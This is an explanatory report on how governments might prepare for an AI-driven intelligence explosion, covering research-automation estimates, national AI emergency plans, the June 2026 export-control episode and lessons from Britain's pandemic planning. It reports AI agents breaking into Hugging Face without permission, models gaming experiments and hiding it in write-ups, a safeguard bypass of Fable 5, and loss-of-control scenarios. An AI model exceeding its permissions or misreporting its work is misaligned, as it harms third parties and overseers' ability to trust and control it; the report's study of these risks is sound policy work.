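# Preparing institutions in advance for an intelligence explosion

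## What is an intelligence explosion, and why prepare institutions before it starts?

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI itself, in which advances that would otherwise take years happen in months or less. The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument in 1966 that a machine good enough at designing machines could design its own successor, which could design a better one, and so on. This was a thought experiment for half a century, but it now concerns governments because AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them, and those companies want to automate the rest of the research.

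Preparing institutions for an intelligence explosion means writing contingency plans that settle who would do what, hiring technical staff, drafting laws, and negotiating agreements while there is still time to debate them. The reason to do this early is that legislatures, ministries and treaty conferences take years to act. If AI progress ran ten times faster than it does now, they would have to deal with the results using roughly the powers and staff they had at the start.

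### How the feedback loop works

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give the fullest recent account of the mechanism in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable models). They focus on software, which includes algorithms, training data, code and research methods. Better chips also speed up AI, but they need factories that take years to build, whereas a developer can use a better model in its own research almost at once.

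The loop begins when models take over research tasks such as writing code and running experiments, which in effect enlarges the research staff. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments a language model reads and writes). In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would be equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers, whereas a frontier developer today employs thousands. Chan and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that a model as good as an expert researcher would cost no more to run than today's models do.

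This larger staff then finds better training methods and more efficient ways to run models. The next generation is cheaper, so the company can run more copies, or more capable, so each copy does better work. Either way, the company's research capacity grows again. Other technologies have similar loops. Engineers, for example, design chips with software that runs on chips. AI would differ in the share of the work that is inside the loop. While people still do half of the research, the speed of their work limits overall progress. As their share shrinks, each software advance speeds up more of the research.

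### Returns to research effort

A loop can feed itself and still slow down, because good ideas get harder to find. Economists describe the balance with a quantity called the returns to research effort, written r. Loosely, r is the number of times software quality doubles when research labour doubles. Under full automation, each doubling of quality also doubles the labour available for the next round, so everything turns on whether r is above or below 1:

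- With r below 1, a round of improvement yields less than it took to produce, and progress slows over time.
- With r equal to 1, the larger staff exactly offsets the harder problems, and progress continues at a steady rate.
- With r above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the one before, for as long as r stays there.

In the model that Chan and colleagues use, software quality A grows according to dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ. Here E is research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, given that people duplicate each other's work, and β measures how fast ideas become harder to find. If AI systems do all the research, E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which increases as A grows only if the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1.

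The estimates come from Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI in 2025. They used historical data from three subfields of AI research and found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaged across the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which means each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues start from a first doubling of four and a half months, in line with recent trends, and find that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 17 months of full automation, so that a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

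The result is sensitive to r. With r at 1.2 and β unchanged, the same calculation gives about two and a half years instead of 17 months, and if r is below 1, the acceleration never happens. Two of the three estimates have 90% intervals that extend below 1, one of them to 0.38. Computing power also grew very fast in the years the data cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may be due to hardware, which would make the true r lower. But the estimates mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and counting those would raise r. Ho and Whitfill themselves think the debate rests on shaky data and needs experiments. The five-week figure therefore illustrates what the central estimates imply, but it is a poor basis for a timetable.

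### What could slow it down

Chan and colleagues consider four frictions. The first is diminishing returns, which r is an attempt to measure. The calculation does not include the other three.

Computing power is the most contested possible bottleneck. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and a million automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips might spend most of their time waiting to use them. The limited data available suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody has established whether they must. Small experiments sometimes predict what will work at large scale, and better methods of extrapolation might extend those predictions to even larger scales. Training data could also run short, though less so in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check a model's attempts.

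Some tasks may also be hard to automate, and the whole process could then go only as fast as people can do them. A theoretical model that covers hardware as well as software shows that fast enough automation could in principle overcome such bottlenecks. There are no good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they would slow the process.

Finally, some processes take time, such as large training runs, which can last three months or more. At ten times today's pace, three months would bring what now takes two and a half years, so an explosion would have to get most of its gains from shorter runs or from repeatedly improving an existing model. Developers already do both, but how far either can go is unknown. This constraint looks like the least studied of the four.

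### How far automation has gone

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes three measures, one of which is an index of how much of the company's AI research its model Claude performs. Anthropic began publishing the index in September 2026. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, sorted them into 542 categories, had Claude investigate how staff carried them out, and had a separate Claude model rate the degree of automation. In August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

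AI can do a rising share of tasks without speeding up progress, since the remaining work can hold everything up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess that staff would have to work about five times faster for AI progress to double. Measuring the pace of progress directly is therefore more useful than measuring the share of tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, attempted this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and concluded that its models were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and they guessed that AI accounted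 for about 80% of the current acceleration.

That is the best evidence so far that the loop has started, but outsiders cannot check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. When METR included other developers' models in the calculation, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. Progress can also accelerate for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best models' scores began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

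Models have shown limits in tests that require them to do research alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training technique using 3,000 GPU-hours each. They compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method, apparently copied from older techniques, achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjusting for speed. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models reran near-identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups hid or played this down. Two newer models came closer to the human result but still fell short, even though their training data probably included the human method.

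One invention is limited evidence for a general conclusion, and Owen and Bye themselves call recent progress exceptionally fast. But other tests support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* warns that most benchmarks of AI research cover only narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

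These findings are compatible because a model that cannot be trusted with a whole project can still do a quarter of a company's research under supervision, which is enough to speed up that research. The kind of explosion Chan and colleagues calculate requires more than supervised work, because their calculation starts from full automation.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects that point soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10 that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean a system so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give it up, even if the company could replace those researchers with the best in the world. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months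 earlier, the most bullish of them had given even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported hardly any change in their views.

METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the shift, so the forecast adds little independent support for that assessment. The group's record is also mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as their earlier scenario had predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%. A forecast that moves this far in three months is weak evidence for any particular date, but it does suggest that a government could have very little warning.

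### How long a law takes

The European Union's AI Act illustrates the mismatch. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. It set August 2026 as its general date of application, five years and three months after the proposal, with some duties for high-risk products applying later.

At ten times today's pace, the same stretch would contain more than 52 years of AI progress. That pace probably wouldn't last that long, since the gains must eventually run into physical limits. The 17-month estimate gives a more realistic comparison. If the Commission had proposed the law on the day AI research became fully automatic, the pace would have reached tenfold almost four years before the law generally applied. Even at the doubled pace that METR estimates for Anthropic, ten and a half years of progress would have occurred between the first draft and the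 law's general application.

The AI Act is an example of slow lawmaking. Parliaments can pass emergency laws in days, as Britain's did with the Coronavirus Act in March 2020. But a law passed that quickly can only rely on powers that somebody has already thought through and agencies that already exist.

### Which preparations can wait

If AI becomes so capable, it might also solve the problems it brings, and much of the preparation would then be wasted. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss this possibility at length and argue in four steps that some preparation cannot wait.

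"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" argues that people would have to make decisions much faster. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The number of AI systems that developers could run near the frontier of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because computing power for running models rises 2.5-fold and efficiency rises tenfold. Once AI systems do as much research as people, total research effort would grow at roughly the AI rate, which the paper argues would bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. People and their institutions would not speed up to match. If history were compressed tenfold, the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide on his reply to Khrushchev.

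Some of these decisions would also be hard to reverse. A group that used AI to take over a state could prevent anyone from ever removing it, and the first country to claim resources in space could turn a brief technical lead into a permanent one. Chan and colleagues add loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot easily stop it. They cite a 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, assigned to work separately on a security test, coordinated with each other, reached the internet without permission and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

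The next claim is that some remedies take a long time to put in place or are available only before an intelligence explosion starts. Treaties take years to negotiate, and AI would not necessarily make the parties agree sooner. Officials need time to learn a subject. Rivals may accept a deal to share power only while neither knows who will come out ahead. This step makes the argument specifically about institutions, and it seems the most secure, since it depends more on how people bargain and learn than on any forecast about AI.

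The last step includes the concession that other work can wait. For example, searching by hand for new drugs makes little sense if AI will soon do it far better. MacAskill and Moorhouse also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late.

A preparation can therefore wait if AI that can help solve the problem will arrive before the problem does, and if no opportunity to deal with it will close in the meantime. Otherwise, the work should start now. They would also start early on anything that brings useful AI to decision-makers sooner, such as clearing civil servants to use the best models.

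MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that preparation should go beyond alignment, the work of giving AI systems the right goals. They acknowledge the main objection, which is that AI far more capable than people will either have goals that conflict with ours and take over, so that no other preparation matters, or share our goals and handle everything else. They answer that this overlooks the period before such AI arrives. People could use AI that is strong but not yet superhuman to seize power, and they would then control the later systems that might have undone the damage.

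The answer resolves the dilemma, but it exposes a weakness in the test, which requires people to know the order in which problems and solutions will arise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that someone in 1925 who tried hard to foresee the next century would have missed many of its major challenges. The test works well for clear cases, such as drug searches on one side and treaties on the other. For cases in between, it is only as reliable as the forecast it depends on, which is one reason MacAskill and Moorhouse favour measures that improve decisions in general over measures aimed at a single danger.

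### What people propose to do beforehand

Chan and colleagues set policymakers three priorities: to see how far the automation of AI research has gone inside the frontier developers, to find ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and to help society adapt to one. Together with MacAskill and Moorhouse's suggestions, they cover these kinds of preparation:

- reports from frontier developers to governments and auditors on how much of their research AI performs, and inspectors who work inside the companies;
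- conditions that a developer must meet before it expands automated research, and the means to pause particular jobs in a data centre;
- a trigger, agreed in advance, that marks the start of an intelligence explosion;
- emergency plans for a loss of control, mass unemployment or an international crisis;
- war games in which officials rehearse their decisions;
- international agreements, with ways to verify that the parties keep to them;
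- secure AI tools for governments, and staff who know how to use them;
- legal limits on what governments may do with AI, and wide access to it for citizens and courts;
- defences against misuse, such as medical countermeasures to engineered viruses;
- early rules for matters that hardly any law covers yet, such as property in space and the status of AI systems that might be conscious.

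## What plans for an AI emergency exist today?

Governments have few plans for an AI emergency, and nearly all of them deal with a single incident, such as a cyberattack by an AI system, rather than months of accelerating progress. Even for incidents, most countries would rely on plans made for other dangers. China is the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis, according to *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026), an article in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist.

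### China

In February 2025, Chinese authorities released a new National Emergency Response Plan that lists AI security alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and data security as an area for monitoring and prevention. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) takes this as a sign that officials are seriously considering AI catastrophes, which would cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China needed early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

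The practical detail is in a guide that TC260, a national committee for technical standards, issued in September 2025 for companies that provide generative AI services. It has ten categories of incident, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, and four levels of severity. The steps follow the four phases of China's Emergency Response Law:

- prevention and preparedness, in which companies invest in their defences before anything happens;
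- monitoring and early warning, preferably with automatic checks on what goes into and comes out of a model;
- response and rescue, in which companies act quickly on an emergency they have identified;
- recovery and reconstruction, which includes a review of how well they responded.

The guide tells companies what to do in an ordinary security incident, but it is less useful in a catastrophe. Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese AI rules mainly target harmful content and security flaws, while measures to reduce catastrophic risk during research and development remain underdeveloped. They want regulators to require if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to take a specified safety measure if its model reaches a specified level of ability. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Their proposal would therefore strengthen the first two phases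 but add little to the third, when the emergency is under way.

### Australia and Britain

Australia's National AI Plan, published in December 2025, commits the government to handling AI incidents under its general crisis framework. That framework gives each type of hazard a lead minister, a coordinating department and a national plan, but AI has no entry of its own. The closest entry is for cyber incidents, where the cybersecurity minister leads the response and the Department of Home Affairs coordinates it.

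The Strategist argues that Australia's definition of a cyber incident is a poor fit for AI emergencies. The definition covers events that affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data, and an AI model that coaches someone through making a biological weapon affects none of these. Officials could lose time working out who is in charge and then call in the wrong people. The article proposes keeping the general framework, adding AI as an explicit category and writing a dedicated plan. The plan would set out who can authorise steps such as restricting access to a model or isolating affected systems, and how those steps would affect essential services that depend on AI.

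AI developers, data centre operators and safety researchers mostly do not know how Australian emergency management works, and officials do not know what those people can do. They could fix that with a few meetings and exercises. It would take longer to close the gap in Australia's critical infrastructure law, which does not treat the computing behind frontier AI as a distinct source of risk.

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, concluded that the British government lacks the legal powers it would need to intervene in an AI crisis. Its report, which Gevao summarises in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, calls AI companies' voluntary commitments "imperfect and fragile". The Centre wants an AI bill that would let ministers demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to models during an emergency. Companies would also have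 to report serious incidents. According to TIME, the emergencies the Centre has in mind include a terrorist attack and the disruption of critical infrastructure.

When the Centre reported, the government had not announced what its AI bill would contain. A separate bill on the cyber resilience of essential services was still going through the House of Commons in May 2026, according to Parliament's science office, POST. *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026) reports that researchers at the Alan Turing Institute have called for a strategy to respond when people use AI to spread falsehoods and incite violence after events such as terror attacks. The strategy would apply even when AI had nothing to do with the original event.

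### What the United States promised

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House promised to add AI to the government's existing incident response procedures. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reported that the Commerce Department's centre for AI testing, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was to work with industry on standards, response frameworks and equipment for response teams. The plan also encouraged the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to update its playbooks. The administration wanted a centre through which companies and agencies could share information about AI threats.

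Progress has been slow. Early in 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive, a CISA official said that the information-sharing centre had no timeline and that a draft memo was still circulating among agencies. In May, ten months after the Action Plan, Raunak and Cihon (2026) described their work as "sketching the problem space" in a government presentation, *AI Incident Management*.

CISA had already published a playbook six months before the Action Plan (CISA, 2025). It explains how companies can voluntarily share information about cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and what the agency does with that information. Officials and companies had also held a joint exercise simulating a cyberattack on a critical AI system, described in Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Participants said afterwards that such an attack would need a different playbook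 from an ordinary hack. These preparations are useful, but they offer little guidance on what to do if an AI system is itself the attacker.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, calls the Action Plan a high-level blueprint that has gaps and leaves unclear who has the authority to act. It recommends building the government's ability to see what is happening, change policy quickly and respond to incidents. Under its proposals, CAISI would become the lead agency for AI risks, with adequate funding. The White House science office would prepare a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary measures fall short. Companies and agencies would hold regular exercises, and the government would discuss incident response with other countries, including adversaries.

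### The export controls of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up voluntary government vetting of the most advanced AI models for up to a month before release. Ten days later, his administration used export law to get two models off the market.

Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* how the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most powerful model, and only selected organisations could use it. Fable 5 was a version with more safeguards for the general public. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours of receiving the letter.

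Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to an Anthropic statement that MLex (2026) summarised. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the flaw could make a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Outsiders could not tell who was right. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons.

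The legal basis was also shaky. Commerce can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It had often used such letters to block sales of chip technology to China, but never to control access to an AI model. The letter invoked a section of a 2018 law on emerging and foundational technologies, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. But people who use a model over the internet never receive the model, and export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software on American servers. The House had passed a bill in January to extend the law to such use, which suggests many lawmakers thought the law did not already cover it. The letter targeted the models, according to an essay in the Harvard Law Review. Commerce might have had a better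 argument if it had targeted particular dangerous outputs instead.

The government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on June 30. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity and work with it on future releases, according to AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*. The company also said it would let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

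This shows that the US government can get a cooperative American company to take a model offline within hours. It also shows the harm improvisation can do, since allied governments that had been using Mythos to find flaws in critical systems lost access overnight. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes the irony that, only a week earlier, a presidential memorandum had demanded that no supplier be able to cut off the United States' own national security agencies in this way. In a statement quoted by ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. There was no standard for when to use the power or what evidence it requires.

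The same letter would achieve much less against a model that anyone can download. An article in Lawfare argues that improvised responses will work less well in future episodes, partly because policymakers may be unable to undo the release of an open model.

### What rehearsals have found

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the nonprofit research organisation RAND, divides a government's response to a loss of control into detection, escalation and containment. It finds that governments and developers do not agree on the warning signs, and that there is no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It also finds that containment could fail if an AI system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. The report proposes a shared definition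 of loss of control, regular practice of escalation procedures, protection for whistleblowers and better tracking of computing resources. It also suggests that governments consider making incident reports compulsory. Most of these measures would be useful in any AI emergency, but the report leaves the most difficult decision, where to set the threshold, to later negotiation.

RAND has also run war games of an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which participants play the president's senior national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents that have spread through networks worldwide and begun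 to take over factories.

The players' decisions depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they would treat it as an act of war and prepare to prevent Chinese action around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help quickly to lock down networks. Doing both would be very difficult, so they wanted a way to trace attacks quickly and a private channel to Beijing that already worked before the crisis.

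Players in all four runs also wanted to shut down the systems at greatest risk, but they doubted that the government could. They did not know which infrastructure was most vulnerable or how to disconnect it safely, and many of the machines belonged to private companies, some of them abroad. They wanted backups for finance, food and health care. Backups would also make leaders more likely to order a drastic shutdown, because they would expect the country to get through it. The players identified some no-regret measures, worth taking whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres.

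This evidence comes from a small group. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials, and 11 of those took part in the same run. The designers deliberately withheld the attacker's identity, so the players' concern with it is unsurprising. The players' view that the United States had no adequate plan deserves more weight, because some of them had held the jobs they were playing.

Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are also preparing for an AI catastrophe, by working through what would happen politically afterward. They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many insiders expect a major event within six to twelve months, although OpenAI says it does not treat its scenarios as inevitable. The planning focuses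 mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the laws that would follow, which may be sensible for them but would not help a government restore power.

### One case in four countries

If someone found an unreleased AI model running on rented computers outside its developer's control, these arrangements would work in some respects and fail in others.

A government would probably not be the first to notice an AI emergency. No US agency can verify what is running on the most powerful AI chips, according to The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy. Somani and colleagues found that detection depends mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring. Developers can also miss things. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI reportedly did not notice until after someone had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging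 Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Hugging Face could at least raise the alarm. If a model has not yet done visible harm, there might be no victim to do so, and the company that rents out the computers might see only a paying customer.

Once the developer knew, it might have to tell a government, by a deadline that depends on the harm. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, which looks like the closest match here. A bill in Congress would give developers seven days to notify the Commerce Department, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Rep. Lieu's office. The office also promotes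 a separate bill to require a kill switch. Reporting is only the first step, and The Future Society notes that no federal plan covers what happens after an AI system crosses a dangerous threshold.

The next problem is who takes charge:

- In China, the developer could turn to TC260's guide, but the guide covers AI services, and this model has never been part of one. Officials would probably fall back on the general emergency system.
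- In Australia, the cybersecurity minister would probably lead. The case fits the definition of a cyber incident better than most AI emergencies, because a secret model has left its owner's control. But the cyber plan might not bring in people who understand how the model behaves.
- In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre leads the defence against cyber threats, so it would be the natural place to start.
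- In the United States, the FBI, CISA and the Commerce Department would all have a claim. CNAS's proposal to name CAISI as the lead agency suggests that nobody had settled the matter by late 2025.

Whoever led the response would need help from the developer, which knows the model best, and from the company that owns the computers. If these were in different countries, at least two governments would be involved. For Australia, both would often be abroad, so The Strategist calls for working lines of communication, particularly with Washington. An emergency involving an American developer and Chinese computers would need the kind of channel that RAND's players wanted.

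The quickest way to stop the model would be for the computers' owner to end the rental, which requires no special powers. But the owner might refuse, or hesitate because a shutdown would also hurt other customers. According to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, British ministers lack the power to direct AI companies in a crisis. Australia's emergency powers over critical infrastructure might apply, but the law does not clearly cover AI computing. An American export letter to the developer would be useless because the developer no longer controls this copy. A letter to the computers' owner would raise the same legal doubts as the one in June. In many countries police could seize the machines with a court's permission, but they would need evidence of a crime and could act only within their own borders. China would probably have the least trouble because its emergency system already lets officials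 mobilise resources rapidly.

Stopping one copy of the model would not show whether there were others. In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investor that serves US intelligence agencies, warns in its *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong. The guidebook therefore recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before deployment. In this case the model was never deployed, so a developer would have to write the plan earlier, during testing.

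### Plans for months of accelerating change

Incident plans are designed for an event with a clear start, someone in charge, and an eventual return to normal. The last of the four phases in China's plan is recovery. RAND's war game takes place over a single week, and players assume technology and world politics are much as they are today. An intelligence explosion might have no obvious first day, and if AI kept improving, there would be no return to normal. Many of its effects, such as layoffs in one industry or a rise in software flaws, might look small enough for an ordinary department to handle.

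A few proposals do address a longer period. CNAS recommends contingency plans for a range of AI risks so that the government can change policy faster. It also recommends regular reports to Congress on new risks. The European code requires developers that sign it to define levels of risk, including at least one beyond what current models can do, and to estimate when they might pass the highest. Zhang and colleagues point out that authorities could use these estimates to plan. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, has "yellow lines" that require extra precautions and "red lines" that can halt a model's development or release.

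These plans would give governments some warning and set some limits on developers, but they do not specify what governments would do as AI progress sped up. When METR concluded in October 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, none of the plans described here covered how officials should respond.

Smith and colleagues argue for concentrating on incidents because they think the effects of highly capable AI are so uncertain that US policy will probably develop through crises. Much of this preparation would also help in an intelligence explosion, since a government would be better placed if it could trace an attack and reach the right companies. But crises take up senior officials' time, and an intelligence explosion could bring several at once. The dispute over Anthropic's models concerned one company and lasted 18 days. If AI advanced at ten times today's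 pace, that would be enough time for about six months of progress at the current rate.

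## Did pandemic plans work when a pandemic came?

Most plans for an AI emergency have never been used, so evidence on whether such planning works has to come from other emergencies. COVID-19 is the best-documented test. Many governments had pandemic plans before 2020, and several have since investigated how those plans performed.

The sociologist Lee Clarke described one way a plan can fail long before anyone needs it. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), he used the term "fantasy documents" for plans that signal an organisation has a danger under control but don't enable it to respond. His main cases were American:

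- Before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, the oil industry's spill plan promised equipment on the scene within five hours. The barge meant to carry it was out of service, and the equipment took more than twelve hours to arrive.
- The Long Island Lighting Company planned to evacuate the area around its Shoreham nuclear plant. The county government thought a safe evacuation was impossible and refused to take part, so the company proposed to have its own employees direct the traffic.
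- Civil defence officials planned to move the populations of American cities to the countryside in the days before a nuclear war.

In each case the planners compared something nobody had experienced with something familiar. They treated a huge oil spill as a larger version of the small ones crews regularly cleaned up, and a flight from radiation as something like a hurricane evacuation. Clarke did not think they were lying, and many of them believed in their plans.

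His account suggests four signs that a plan is a fantasy document. Nobody has relevant experience of the event at the scale the plan covers. The plan relies on a comparison with an easier problem. It promises things that depend on people or equipment the organisation does not have. Its real audience is regulators or the public, rather than the people who would carry it out.

There has never been an intelligence explosion, so any plan for one would show the first sign. The other three are therefore more useful for telling good AI plans from bad ones. Clarke chose cases that illustrated his idea, and only the oil plan was tested in a real emergency, so his book explains how such plans arise but can't show how common they are.

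### Britain's influenza plan

Britain went into 2020 with an excellent reputation for emergency planning. A member told the House of Lords (2023) that the head of the government's emergency planning secretariat had said other governments regarded Britain's risk assessment as a gold standard. But *Module 1*, the first report of the public inquiry chaired by Hallett (2024), concluded that the country was "ill prepared for dealing with a catastrophic emergency" of any kind. The inquiry could compel witnesses and documents, and it drew on more than 200 witness statements.

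The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. It assumed that, in a bad case, half the population would fall ill and 2.5% of those people would die, which would mean 837,500 deaths among the 67 million people living in Britain in 2020. Its stated aim was to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. Hallett points out that being well prepared meant being able to manage that many deaths rather than prevent them.

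The strategy assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading, or slow it enough to buy time, so it gave little attention to how the country might try. It had no plan for suppression, which means restricting contact so severely that infections fall. It relied on voluntary compliance and never considered a lockdown. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when the pandemic began, told the Inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" was a bigger mistake than planning for the wrong virus. He had an interest in blaming a plan he had inherited, and he had been in charge of it for about 18 months before the pandemic, but Hallett found the same gap in the documents.

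The choice of virus did matter, because it determined which dangers officials planned for. British planners work from reasonable worst-case scenarios, the worst versions of a risk that they consider plausible enough to plan for. In 2019 their two scenarios for infectious disease were an influenza pandemic with 820,000 deaths and an outbreak of a new non-influenza disease, based on the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003, with 200 deaths. COVID-19 fell between the two, with more than 225,000 deaths in Britain by June 2023. Officials had expected to be able to adapt the influenza plan to other respiratory diseases, but the government virtually abandoned it almost at once.

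A strong example of what Clarke had in mind is a British plan for SARS that may never have existed. Between 2008 and 2019, British risk assessments repeatedly mentioned a national contingency plan for the disease. When the Inquiry asked for the plan, it received only interim plans that two health agencies had written for their own use. Hallett was not satisfied that there had ever been a national one.

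Hallett rejects the idea that COVID-19 was unforeseeable, because the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS had already caused deadly outbreaks. But she agrees with experts across the Western world, who had ranked influenza as the greatest danger, that it still is. Katharine Hammond, who ran the emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, said that nobody could reasonably plan for everything and that her staff lacked the capacity to work through many pandemic scenarios.

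The case for her view doesn't depend on anyone having guessed the right virus. The health service already tested, traced and isolated people in small outbreaks of dangerous diseases. A system that could do the same for many thousands of people would have been useful against several kinds of pandemic. Nobody built one, because officials planned for small outbreaks and pandemics separately.

### What Exercise Cygnus found

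In October 2016 the government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. More than 950 people took part over three days, in a scenario set several weeks into an outbreak. The Independent's *Government's 'fatal strategic flaws' in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths* reports the exercise's conclusion that the country's capacity was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". A smaller exercise that year, Alice, had rehearsed an outbreak of MERS. Its participants asked for a paper on South Korea's recent experience of the disease and for work on quarantine and contact tracing.

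Cygnus exposed weaknesses, but the government was slow to correct them. According to evidence at the Inquiry, officials counted only eight of the exercise's 22 lessons as fully addressed by June 2020. The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans* recounts that the programme was already two years behind schedule in 2019, when preparations for a no-deal Brexit delayed it further. The government published its report on Cygnus only in October 2020, after a newspaper had obtained a leaked copy.

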